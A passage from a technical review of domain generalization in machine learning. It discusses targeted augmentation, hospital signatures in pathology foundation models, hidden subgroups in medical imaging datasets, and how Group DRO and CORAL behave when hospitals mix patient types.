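They use this division to compare three kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. Generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, changes only the features in the bottom left cell. Domain-invariant augmentation aims to randomize everything in the right-hand column. Their proposal, targeted augmentation, randomizes stain colour or the position of the trees but preserves habitat and cancer stage.

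A linear model gives the cost of discarding too much. Each camera has a habitat $\mu$, a list of numbers with variance $\tau^2$, and the label depends on it through $\beta^\top\mu$. The model sees only a noisy version of $\mu$ in each image, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$. A model that makes the best use of the noisy habitat features is left with an expected squared error of $\tau^2\|\beta\|^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ from this source, and a model that ignores them is left with $\tau^2\|\beta\|^2$. The cost of ignoring habitat is the difference:

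$$\tau^2\|\beta\|^2 - \frac{\tau^2\|\beta\|^2}{1+\gamma^2} = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

The number of training cameras does not appear in the formula, so adding cameras never reduces this cost.

Keeping every feature also increases error when there are few domains. If $D$ training domains differ in $p$ features and $D<p$, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected excess error of ordinary training is at least the same quantity multiplied by $1 - D/p$. Their simulations use 5 useful and 500 useless domain features, so 50 training domains give a factor of about 0.9. The proof assumes unlimited images per domain, so this error comes from having too few cameras, not too few photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona similarly found that doubling the images from the same cameras barely helped. With targeted augmentation, only the 5 useful features matter, and once there are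 enough domains, the bound on the excess error falls roughly as $(\log D)/D$.

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera that had recorded the same species. An elephant could be pasted onto a background from another savanna camera, for example, but not onto one from Guatemala. For BirdCalls, a dataset of birdsong from different microphones, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the volume. As a check, they repeated both experiments with backgrounds from anywhere. The scores on unseen cameras and microphones are macro F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms for each species and then averages over species.

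| Dataset | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| BirdCalls | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.8% |

Ignoring habitat when choosing backgrounds lowered scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, but augmentation still beat no augmentation whether or not it took habitat into account. The linear theory predicts worse results from randomizing too much, but it assumes unlimited data. In the simulations with few examples, removing every domain feature also helped as long as there were few domains. Algorithms designed to find features common to all domains, including CORAL and IRM, mostly scored below ordinary training on iWildCam. The comparison of backgrounds does not isolate the effect of habitat, since cameras that recorded the same species may also share a camera model or a time of day.

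On Camelyon17, the targeted augmentation varies only the colours of the two dyes. With it, accuracy at the unseen hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best other method. Colour therefore seems to account for much of the loss at that hospital, at least for the network in that experiment. When Gao and colleagues instead fine-tuned CLIP, a larger model pretrained on images and captions, accuracy was 96.0% without the augmentation and 97.1% with it. The hospitals and dyes were the same in both experiments, so how much a given difference lowers accuracy depends on the model as well as the domain.

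Targeted augmentation requires knowing in advance which features are useless and, for iWildCam, having an outline of each animal. The model can instead infer what kind of domain it is in. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) condenses a few unlabelled images from a new domain into a summary that guides predictions for the rest. Training makes the summaries of images from the same domain more similar and those from different domains less similar, which is nearly the opposite of what CORAL does to features.

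### Domains built around a single cause

Scanning the same slide on two machines shows the scanner's effect more directly. The patient, tissue, dye and true label are identical in both images, so any systematic difference between a model's outputs on them comes from the scanning. Hospital labels do not allow this comparison because each slide belongs to only one hospital.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled experiments of this kind on soft tissue tumours, with seven models. Several large pretrained models performed encouragingly well under changes of stain and scanner, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied stains. Kömen and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which Filiot and colleagues applied different stains and scanners to the same slides and saw substantial changes in the models' features. The two findings are compatible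 because a model's features can change substantially without changing its diagnosis. Kömen and colleagues also note that Filiot's design left out tissue fixation, slice thickness and slide quality.

The MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization) competitions fall between these experiments and a benchmark like Camelyon17. The task is to find dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a cancer is. The 2021 edition varied the scanner and tested models on images from unseen scanners. The 2022 edition also varied tumour type and species, with six domains for training and ten others for testing. The best team reached an F1 score of 0.764. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) reports small but statistically significant drops in performance on cats, spindle-shaped cells and a new scanner, none of which had appeared in training.

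Widening the range of domains made the causes harder to separate. The 2025 edition tested models on twelve human, dog and cat tumours, and the organizers scanned each type on only one of four scanner models. Five types, from all three species, share a scanner, so tumours can be compared with the scanner held fixed, but no type can be compared across scanners. The only two tumour types from a Hungarian university are also the only ones scanned at about twice the resolution of the rest, so a poor result on them could come from the tumours, the laboratory or the scanner. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), a survey that compared 28 algorithms on the 2022 training data, similarly concludes that all the kinds of shift it distinguishes may be present and that testing them one at a time is not feasible. The best algorithm in its comparison varied the stain colours, which suggests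 that stain was an important cause there as well.

Class frequencies differ sharply too. The 2025 test set contains 657 dividing cells from cat lymphoma and 36 from human glioblastoma, although each type has ten cases. The main score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}},$$

where TP counts the dividing cells that a model found, FN those it missed and FP its false alarms. A detector that found 80% of the dividing cells and raised 50 false alarms in each tumour type would score 0.85 on the lymphoma and 0.50 on the glioblastoma. The lower score would not mean that dividing cells are harder to recognize in glioblastoma, only that they are rarer.

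The best-controlled comparison in MIDOG 2025 is between regions of the same slide. From nearly every slide, the organizers took a traditional region with many dividing cells, a random region, and a difficult region full of cells easily mistaken for dividing ones. Patient, stain and scanner are the same in all three. The false positive rate was 208% higher in the difficult regions than in the traditional ones, or about three times as high. A team's score on the traditional regions also poorly predicted its score on the difficult ones. Earlier competitions had tested only the traditional regions, so a model could pass a test on new scanners and species and still fail on another part of a familiar slide.

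### The hospital in a model's features

Since WILDS appeared, developers of pathology models have often started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides, and used its features for many diagnostic tasks. Despite this varied training, evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that the features of most of these models still strongly reflect which hospital a slide came from.

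The measure that started this work comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, the collection of slides in which Howard and colleagues had found institutional signatures, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the $k=50$ patches with the most similar features, and counted how many shared its cancer type $y$ and how many shared its centre $c$. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

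$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the neighbours of patch $i$. A value below one means similarity reflects the centre more than the cancer. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above one, at 1.2. The lowest reported value was 0.74, for Phikon-v2. The formula probably understates the differences between models, because each slide supplied ten patches and neighbours from the same slide count in both totals, which pulls every ratio towards one.

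A simple classifier on the same features identified the centre with an accuracy of 93% to 99%, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. Always guessing the most common centre would have been right 25% of the time. Information about the centre is not necessarily harmful, since a later classifier could ignore it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors. For breast and colon cancer, which had slides from all five centres, they checked where the misleading neighbours of misclassified patches came from. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Patches that this neighbour-based classifier got wrong because of their centre were also more likely to be misclassified by logistic regression, even though it can give the centre's features no weight.

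Kömen and colleagues extended the approach into a benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 foundation models they tested had robustness deficits. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the models' features predicted the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. PathoROB's index uses a different scale, on which 1 would mean full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) quotes a range of 0.463 to 0.877 from the 2025 version of the study. Models with more training data tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.692). The differences between models also look fairly stable, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026)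 ranked 20 models with another measure and found similar orders on three benchmarks.

These studies treat differences between centres as technical noise, which is partly an assumption. PathoROB balances its data by biological class and centre, so a classifier cannot identify a hospital merely by its share of tumours. The patients may still differ in age, ancestry or stage of disease, all of which may leave traces in tissue. An accuracy of 98% in naming the hospital is therefore an upper limit on how well stain, scanner and preparation alone could identify it.

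Researchers disagree about whether the signature can be removed safely. De Jong and colleagues doubt that it can be removed afterwards without bias, because patient groups differ between centres and the features that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease. But *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) made ten models less sensitive to scanners and stains. Their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their performance on other diagnostic benchmarks also improved. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, suppressed the features that predict the hospital and reports that disease classification was as good or better.

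The fine-tuning result is easy to reconcile with the habitat experiments because it targeted scanners and stains, which is more like changing where the trees are in an image than removing the habitat. Zhang's result is harder to reconcile with the view that removing domain information hurts, because the method targets whatever predicts the hospital. Balanced data can't show whether removal hurts, because the harm would appear only when the mix of patients differs between hospitals.

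## Subgroups hidden inside a domain

A model's score can vary between hospitals because their mix of patients differs, even when its accuracy on each type of patient is the same everywhere. For example, a detector that is good at finding one type of tumour and poor at finding another will score higher at hospitals that mostly see the first type. The hospital label doesn't record which types of tumour the patients have or how common each type is.

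In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) say a dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unrecognized subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its performance and, in medicine, patient outcomes. One of their examples is the label "lung cancer", which covers solid and subsolid tumours, whether near the centre of the lung or its edge.

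### Label noise, label shift and labelled minorities

Label noise means some recorded answers are wrong. If annotators mislabelled 5% of all X-rays at random, the errors would affect every type of case about equally and no subgroup would stand out. Label noise overlaps with the problem of hidden subgroups when the wrong labels are concentrated in one type of case.

Label shift is a difference in class frequencies between domains, whereas hidden subgroups can divide a single class. Suppose that 10% of the X-rays at each of two hospitals show a collapsed lung, but that most of these patients have already had treatment at one hospital and few have at the other. With $s$ for the subgroup,

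$$P_1(y) = P_2(y), \qquad P_1(s\mid y) \neq P_2(s\mid y).$$

The class frequencies match, so there is no label shift to correct. A collapsed lung nevertheless looks different on average at the two hospitals.

A hidden subgroup differs from a labelled minority group only in that the dataset does not record who belongs to it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the false negative rate for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. Anyone who checks can find this gap because the dataset records age. Hidden subgroups, which may be large, have no such column to sort by.

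### Domain accuracy as a weighted average

Let $\pi_d(s)$ be the share of domain $d$ that belongs to subgroup $s$, and $a_d(s)$ the model's accuracy on that subgroup in that domain. The accuracy on the whole domain is

$$A_d = \sum_s \pi_d(s)\,a_d(s).$$

Suppose a model is right on 95% of typical cases and 50% of unusual ones. At a hospital where 90% of cases are typical, its accuracy is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 90.5\%$. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 72.5%. The 18-point drop comes entirely from the mix of cases, because the model's accuracy on each type of case is the same at both hospitals. A researcher who saw only the overall scores might look for a difference in scanners or dyes. The way to reduce the drop is to improve the model on unusual cases, and the examples for that could come from the first hospital.

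If the test data has subgroup labels, weighting the subgroups the same way in every domain removes the effect of differences in their mix. With equal weights, both hospitals score 72.5%.

Without such labels, a good average says surprisingly little about the worst subgroup. Accuracy on the remaining cases cannot exceed 100%, which implies only that

$$a_d(s) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-A_d}{\pi_d(s)}.$$

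If a model's accuracy on a domain is 90.5% and a subgroup makes up 10% of the cases, its accuracy on that subgroup could be as low as 5%.

The mix of cases can also change which model scores higher. A second model that scores 97% on typical cases and 40% on unusual ones would do better than the original at the first hospital, with 91.3%, but worse at the second, with 68.5%.

### Fractures, worn joints and chest drains

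Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured subgroup performance on three collections of X-rays. The first came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where Gale and colleagues had trained a model to detect hip fractures. The model had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The model had detected 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for about seven of the roughly twelve the model missed.

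Oakden-Rayner and colleagues take these results as evidence that rarity and subtle appearance both lower performance. The evidence for rarity is weak, because the model found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which occur lower on the bone and were even rarer, at 5%. But there were only 29 such fractures, so a single miss changes the detection rate by more than three points.

MURA, the second collection, contains X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on 13,942 cases had an overall AUROC of 0.91, but 0.98 on images showing hardware such as implants and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. Joint disease was the most common of the abnormal subclasses that the radiologist labelled, at 43%. Its labels were also the least accurate. The original annotators had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. These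 labelling errors are a plausible cause of the low score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the model's poor performance on this subgroup would harm patients, because degenerative joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

The third case is more worrying. CXR14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One of its labels is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. While reviewing a model's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. About 80% had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for these and 0.77 for the rest, with an overall figure of 0.87. (If both subgroups had the same comparison images, the overall AUROC would be their weighted average, about 0.91, so the shares or the comparison images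 probably differ between these figures.)

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a drained one is usually under control, so the model was worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. An emergency department would see far more of these patients than the test set contained. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model of this type might classify such patients as healthy because they have no drain. Testing on held-out hospitals would not reliably expose the problem, because patients with drains are common in hospitals everywhere.

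### Cell types in RxRx1

In RxRx1, the WILDS dataset of genetically treated cells, the domain is the experimental batch and the subgroup is the cell type. Each batch contains only one of four cell types, so a score averaged over many batches depends on how many batches there are of each type. Koh and colleagues found that ERM did better on HUVEC, the most common type, and worse on U2OS, the rarest.

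| Cell type | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUVEC | 16 (48%) | 1 (25%) | 7 (50%) |
| RPE | 7 (21%) | 1 (25%) | 3 (21%) |
| HepG2 | 7 (21%) | 1 (25%) | 3 (21%) |
| U2OS | 3 (9%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (7%) |

(The WILDS paper lists three U2OS batches for validation, but the totals of four validation batches and five U2OS batches leave room for only one.)

The original baselines include two in-distribution scores for ERM. It reached 35.9% on new images from its training batches. It reached 39.8% on images from the test batches when Koh and colleagues replaced some of its training data with other images from those batches. The official out-of-distribution score was 29.9%, so the loss from unfamiliar batches is 6.0 or 9.9 points, depending on which in-distribution score is used.

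Koh and colleagues attribute the difference between 35.9% and 39.8% mainly to cell types, but based on their counts, cell types can explain at most about half of it. The share of U2OS is two points lower in the test batches than in the training batches, and the other shares barely change. Even a model that got every U2OS image wrong and every other image right would gain only about 2 of the 3.9 points from this change. The rest must come from something else, such as easier batches.

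The mix could explain much more of the gap between validation (19.4%) and test (29.9%), since HUVEC supplies a quarter of the validation batches and half of the test batches. To see what this would require, let $h$ be the accuracy on HUVEC and $o$ the accuracy on each of the other types. Then

$$0.25h + 0.75o = 19.4\%, \qquad 0.5h + 0.5o = 29.9\%,$$

which gives $h \approx 51\%$ and $o \approx 9\%$. A difference that large is possible. But validation has a single batch of each type, and one unusually hard batch could account for part of the gap.

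### Overall scores above every subgroup score

Overall accuracy always lies between the best and worst subgroup accuracies, but overall correlation can fall outside the range of the subgroup correlations. In the original PovertyMap baselines, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in unseen countries was 0.78 overall, 0.59 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural areas. Urban areas in these data are richer on average than rural areas, so a model can achieve a respectable overall correlation largely by distinguishing between the two.

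A small model shows how much this can contribute. Take equal numbers of urban ($g=1$) and rural ($g=-1$) places. Let wealth be $mg+e$ and the prediction be $mg+u$, where $e$ and $u$ have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$ within each group. The overall correlation is then

$$r = \frac{m^2+\rho}{m^2+1}.$$

With $m=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the overall correlation is 0.75. With $\rho=0$, it is still 0.5, even though the predictions contain no information about which villages are poorer than others. An aid agency that wants to find the poorest villages needs the rural correlation.

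The effect of new countries also looks larger within the subgroups. The overall correlation fell by 0.04 between seen and unseen countries, whereas the worse of the urban and rural correlations fell by 0.12. When the training images came from all 23 countries, the rural correlation in the test countries rose from 0.46 to 0.60. WILDS labels images as urban or rural, so only someone who reports results by country alone would miss this subgroup.

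A model's AUROC on combined data can exceed its AUROC on every subgroup. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. As a result, nearly three quarters of the positive-negative pairs used to compute the combined AUROC consisted of a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and a negative image from the NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

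To test whether models exploit this, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new data from the same hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases, so its two AUROCs are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap. But the gap between the original hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for the model trained on these unequal rates, and not for the one trained on equal rates.

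Such differences also exist within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones, using only images from portable scanners, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%).

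That makes a shortcut possible, but a weak one. Emergency images made up only 7% of the portable X-rays from the two departments, and ranking images by department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51. The experiment also measured how well a network recognized the department, and did not show that it detected pneumonia less well in one of them.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested more of these differences. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, with five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about care, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. From the image alone, their models identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, priority orders with 0.79 and fractures with 0.78.

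They then retested the fracture model on sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures. For each fracture image, they picked the most similar image without a fracture, judging similarity by the recorded variables.

| Variables used for matching | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and care variables | 0.52 |

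Once all the variables were matched, the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had predicted fractures mainly from signs of these variables in the image. Matching only on age and sex, the traits researchers most often record, would not have revealed the problem.

The model's design made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and gave the classifier only ten summary features, the directions in which the images varied most. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This compression was likely to remove a faint fracture line. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide model by Gale and colleagues, which zooms in on the hip at high resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 with and without matching, although they had fewer variables to match. The same model missed about 9% of cervical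 fractures, so a model can have a weak subgroup even if it makes little use of shortcuts.

### One camera by day, by night and over the year

A camera trap photographs the same place in daylight and, at night, under infrared light or a flash, so time of day is an obvious candidate for a hidden subgroup. Beery and colleagues list poor illumination and motion blur at night among the main difficulties of camera trap images, but measured performance is not consistently lower at night.

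*ShadowWolf* (2025), a system for labelling wildlife images, generally detected animals better in 334 night images than in 806 daytime ones. Its infrared lamp reaches only 15 metres, so distant animals, which are the hardest to detect, don't appear in the night images. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) reports 98% accuracy at night and 94% by day, but its night images came from eight sites and its daytime images from three. In *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images*, the difference between day and night depended on the model. One detector's accuracy across species ranged from 94.2% to 99.5% by day and from 97.7% to 99.5% at night, while another's fell to 88.2% on dogs at night.

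All three comparisons pool images from several cameras. Night images from a busy forest path and day images from open grassland differ in much more than light. A researcher would have to compare day and night images of the same species at the same camera to isolate the effect of the time of day.

There is better evidence that a camera's images change over months. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided the images from each of 546 cameras into periods of at least 30 days and found large changes in backgrounds and species between consecutive periods. They then tested whether training on a camera's past images improves accuracy on its future ones. Without further training, BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological images, averaged 75.8% accuracy on 20 of the cameras. After ordinary fine-tuning on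 all earlier images from the same camera, its average accuracy on the next period fell to 53.2%.

Change over time was only part of the reason. Many species appeared in few or no images in a given period, and fine-tuning on such imbalanced data harms a model even if nothing else changes. When Jeon and colleagues switched to a method that updates few of the model's parameters and compensates for rare species, the average rose to 82.2%, still below that of a model trained on images from every period. Treating a camera as one fixed distribution $P_d$ is thus an approximation that gets worse the longer the camera stays in place.

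### Listing, auditing and clustering

Researchers have three main ways to find subgroups. The first, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, is to list them in advance and label the test data accordingly, as the radiologist did with hip fractures. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate relevant subsets separately and to collect the metadata that identifies them. A professional body can agree on such a list before anyone sees a model's results. But the list covers only the subgroups its writers thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make it obsolete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the metadata that developers have.

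In error auditing, someone instead looks through the false positives and false negatives for a pattern, such as the missing chest drains. This takes less labelling, because only suspicious subgroups need labels, but it depends on that person noticing the pattern. Rare subgroups are easy to overlook because they contribute few errors.

The third way is to find groups with an algorithm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a network's internal features for all test images of one class and divided them into two to five clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points. They then looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method found the drains without any labels for them. It failed on MURA because hardware and joint disease were about equally common in both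 clusters.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a general objection to clustering features. Training pushes a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, so a scanner fault that causes errors may leave little trace in the features. This can happen, but networks often retain such variation, as the hospital signatures in pathology models show. Researchers can also cluster features from a different network.

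### Discovered groups and metadata groups

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares discovered subgroups with ordinary metadata groups. It finds the subgroups with a modified version of DOMINO (Eyuboglu and colleagues), which combines features from an outside network with the predictions of the model under test.

For each image $x_i$, the pretrained model CLIP supplies a list of features, which the method compresses into a shorter list $z_i$. The model under test supplies its predicted class probabilities $\hat y_i$. The method then fits a mixture of groups by maximizing

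$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_i=j)\,P(z_i\mid S_i=j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_i=j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_i$ is the group of image $i$. Images end up in the same group if they look alike to CLIP and receive similar predictions. A larger $\gamma$ gives the predictions more influence. The original DOMINO also used the true labels, but Bissoto and colleagues removed them so that the method could sort unlabelled images after deployment. They always asked for 15 groups.

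They first tested the method on chest X-rays with two artificial marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared more often on images with the disease, so a model could use it as a shortcut. The lines represented recorded metadata, and the tag represented a hidden cause of performance gaps. Grouping images by the lines missed the larger gaps due to the tag, but the groups discovered by the method revealed them, even though it received no information about either mark.

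The real data had no known hidden cause. On CheXpertPlus, a set of chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, the task was to detect an enlarged heart. The method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups had about 90%. The metadata comparison showed no group that weak. On SLICE-3D, a set of skin lesion images, the method found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy.

Even a good model can have a group with accuracy this low. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so an accuracy of 5% means that the model called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The method groups images partly by the model's predictions, and Bissoto and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 50 for this dataset, so it can produce such a group by collecting the images that the model called malignant. When cancer is rare, most of these images will be benign. With one cancer per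 1,000 lesions, if a model catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of benign lesions, only 8% of the lesions it flags are malignant. Knowing which lesions cause false alarms is useful, but groups based on metadata such as age or sex are formed without using predictions, so the comparison favours the discovered groups.

The metadata baseline also has a narrower range because Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average accuracy of all the metadata groups it belonged to. If accuracy were 90% for women and 60% for patients with fluid in the lungs, an image of a woman with fluid would be assigned 75%. The researchers also averaged accuracy for the discovered groups, but over repeated runs of one method, which should blur real differences less than averaging over unrelated attributes.

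The groups on CheXpertPlus did not correspond well to age, sex or ethnicity. Bissoto and colleagues take this as evidence that the metadata misses the main causes of variation in performance, but it could also mean that some of the groups have no single cause. On SLICE-3D, the groups matched visible traits such as lesion size and colour, which makes them easier to interpret. The synthetic experiment is the most convincing part of the study because the right answer was known. On the real data, the method finds large performance gaps, but it is less certain what the groups have in common.

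### Bad groups that arise by chance

Any search through enough groups will find one with low accuracy, even if no real subgroup exists. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every type of image, and 750 images are divided at random into 15 groups of 50. On average, the worst group will score about 82% and the best about 97%. A search that uses the model's errors to form the groups can find a group with much lower accuracy, because it can put the mistakes together.

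The remedy is to find the groups on one set of data and measure their accuracy on another. Bissoto and colleagues fitted the groups on validation images, then assigned test images to them. A group that had low accuracy only by chance should return to about average on new images. The gap they report between the best and worst groups is still biased, because they choose those groups after seeing the test results. A stricter method would pick the worst group on the validation data and report only that group's test accuracy.

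Still, chance probably does not explain their largest gaps. The CheXpertPlus test set has 22,281 images, or nearly 1,500 per group on average, and random variation in a group of that size is about one percentage point. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, by contrast, chose their clusters and measured the error rates on the same test images, so the difference in error between those clusters is probably exaggerated. The difference in chest drains is better evidence, because they chose the clusters without using the radiologist's drain labels.

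New images from the same hospital can confirm that a subgroup is real there, but they don't show how common it is at the next hospital. In the formula for domain accuracy, that frequency matters as much as how badly the model performs on the subgroup.

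## Training with domain labels when domains are mixed

Group DRO, CORAL and IRM receive a hospital number with each training image but no information about the subgroups inside the hospital. Group DRO compares the average loss between hospitals, CORAL compares the mean and covariance of the features, and IRM compares the best classifier. A hidden subgroup therefore affects each method only through the quantity it compares. That quantity can be the same at two hospitals even if the model fails on the same kind of patient at both, and it can differ for reasons unrelated to unreliable features.

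### Group DRO and equal averages

Suppose that 80% of the cases at each of two hospitals are easy, with an average loss of 0.1, and 20% are hard, with an average loss of 0.9. Both hospitals then have an average loss of

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26.$$

The two hospitals have equal losses, so Group DRO gives the hard cases no extra weight. Suppose a change to the model lowered the loss on hard cases to 0.55 but raised the loss on easy ones to 0.2. The average loss at both hospitals would rise to 0.27, so the original model would score better under both Group DRO and ERM. If the groups were "easy" and "hard" instead of the two hospitals, the changed model would score better under Group DRO, because the worst group's loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.55.

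Group DRO agrees with ERM whenever every hospital has the same mix of subgroups and the loss on each subgroup is the same across hospitals. All hospitals then have equal losses, so the maximum loss equals the average, and Group DRO minimizes the same quantity as ERM.

Group DRO can help when hospitals differ in their share of hard cases, even if nobody has labelled those cases. A hospital's loss is the average of its subgroups' losses, weighted by their shares, so if only the mix differs, the hospital with the largest share of hard cases has the highest loss. If half of the cases at the second hospital were hard, the change to the model would lower the loss there from 0.5 to 0.375, and Group DRO would accept it. But hard cases cannot receive more weight than their largest share at any training hospital, so the training would not cover an emergency department where 80% of cases are hard.

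A hospital may also have a high loss that extra weight can't reduce. If its annotators were careless, it could have the highest loss under every possible model, and Group DRO would concentrate weight on it and do worse on the other hospitals. Something similar may happen in RxRx1. ERM does worse on the rare U2OS cells, so their three training batches probably get much of the weight under Group DRO. In the original baselines, Group DRO's accuracy on new batches was 23.0%, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Koh and colleagues suggest that this dataset is hard for methods that treat all domains alike because it mixes cell types.

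Group DRO also stops working once the network has learned nearly every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to emphasize. Koh and colleagues stop training early for this reason.

Group DRO does better when its labels are closer to the groups that matter. Its one clear gain over ERM in the original WILDS baselines was on CivilComments, where it reached 70.0% accuracy in the worst group, against 56.0% for ERM. Even there, the training groups differed from the scoring groups. Group DRO trained on four groups, defined by the toxicity label and whether a comment mentions Black identity, but its score was the worst result over all eight identities, each combined with the toxicity label.

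### CORAL and unequal class frequencies

An ideal feature for a tumour detector would equal 1 for every tumour patch and 0 for every healthy patch. If 10% of the patches at one hospital and 50% at another contain tumour, the feature's mean would be 0.1 at the first and 0.5 at the second. CORAL would penalize this difference, even though the feature is perfectly reliable at both.

The same thing happens with less perfect features. Let $p_d$ be the share of tumour patches at hospital $d$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be a feature's mean on tumour and healthy patches. If these two means are the same at both hospitals, then

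$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The penalty grows as the feature separates the classes better. When the class frequencies differ, the penalty on the means is zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case the feature's average value carries no information about the class.

Removing that information limits the model's accuracy, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the penalty makes the model label the same share $r$ of patches positive at both hospitals. Its error rate is then at least $|r-0.1|$ at the first hospital and at least $|0.5-r|$ at the second. These bounds add up to at least 0.4, so the two error rates average at least 20%. A weak penalty reduces accuracy less. The featurizer can also shrink a feature to a tenth of its size, which cuts the penalty on its mean by a factor of 100, and the classifier can then multiply the feature by ten to restore it.

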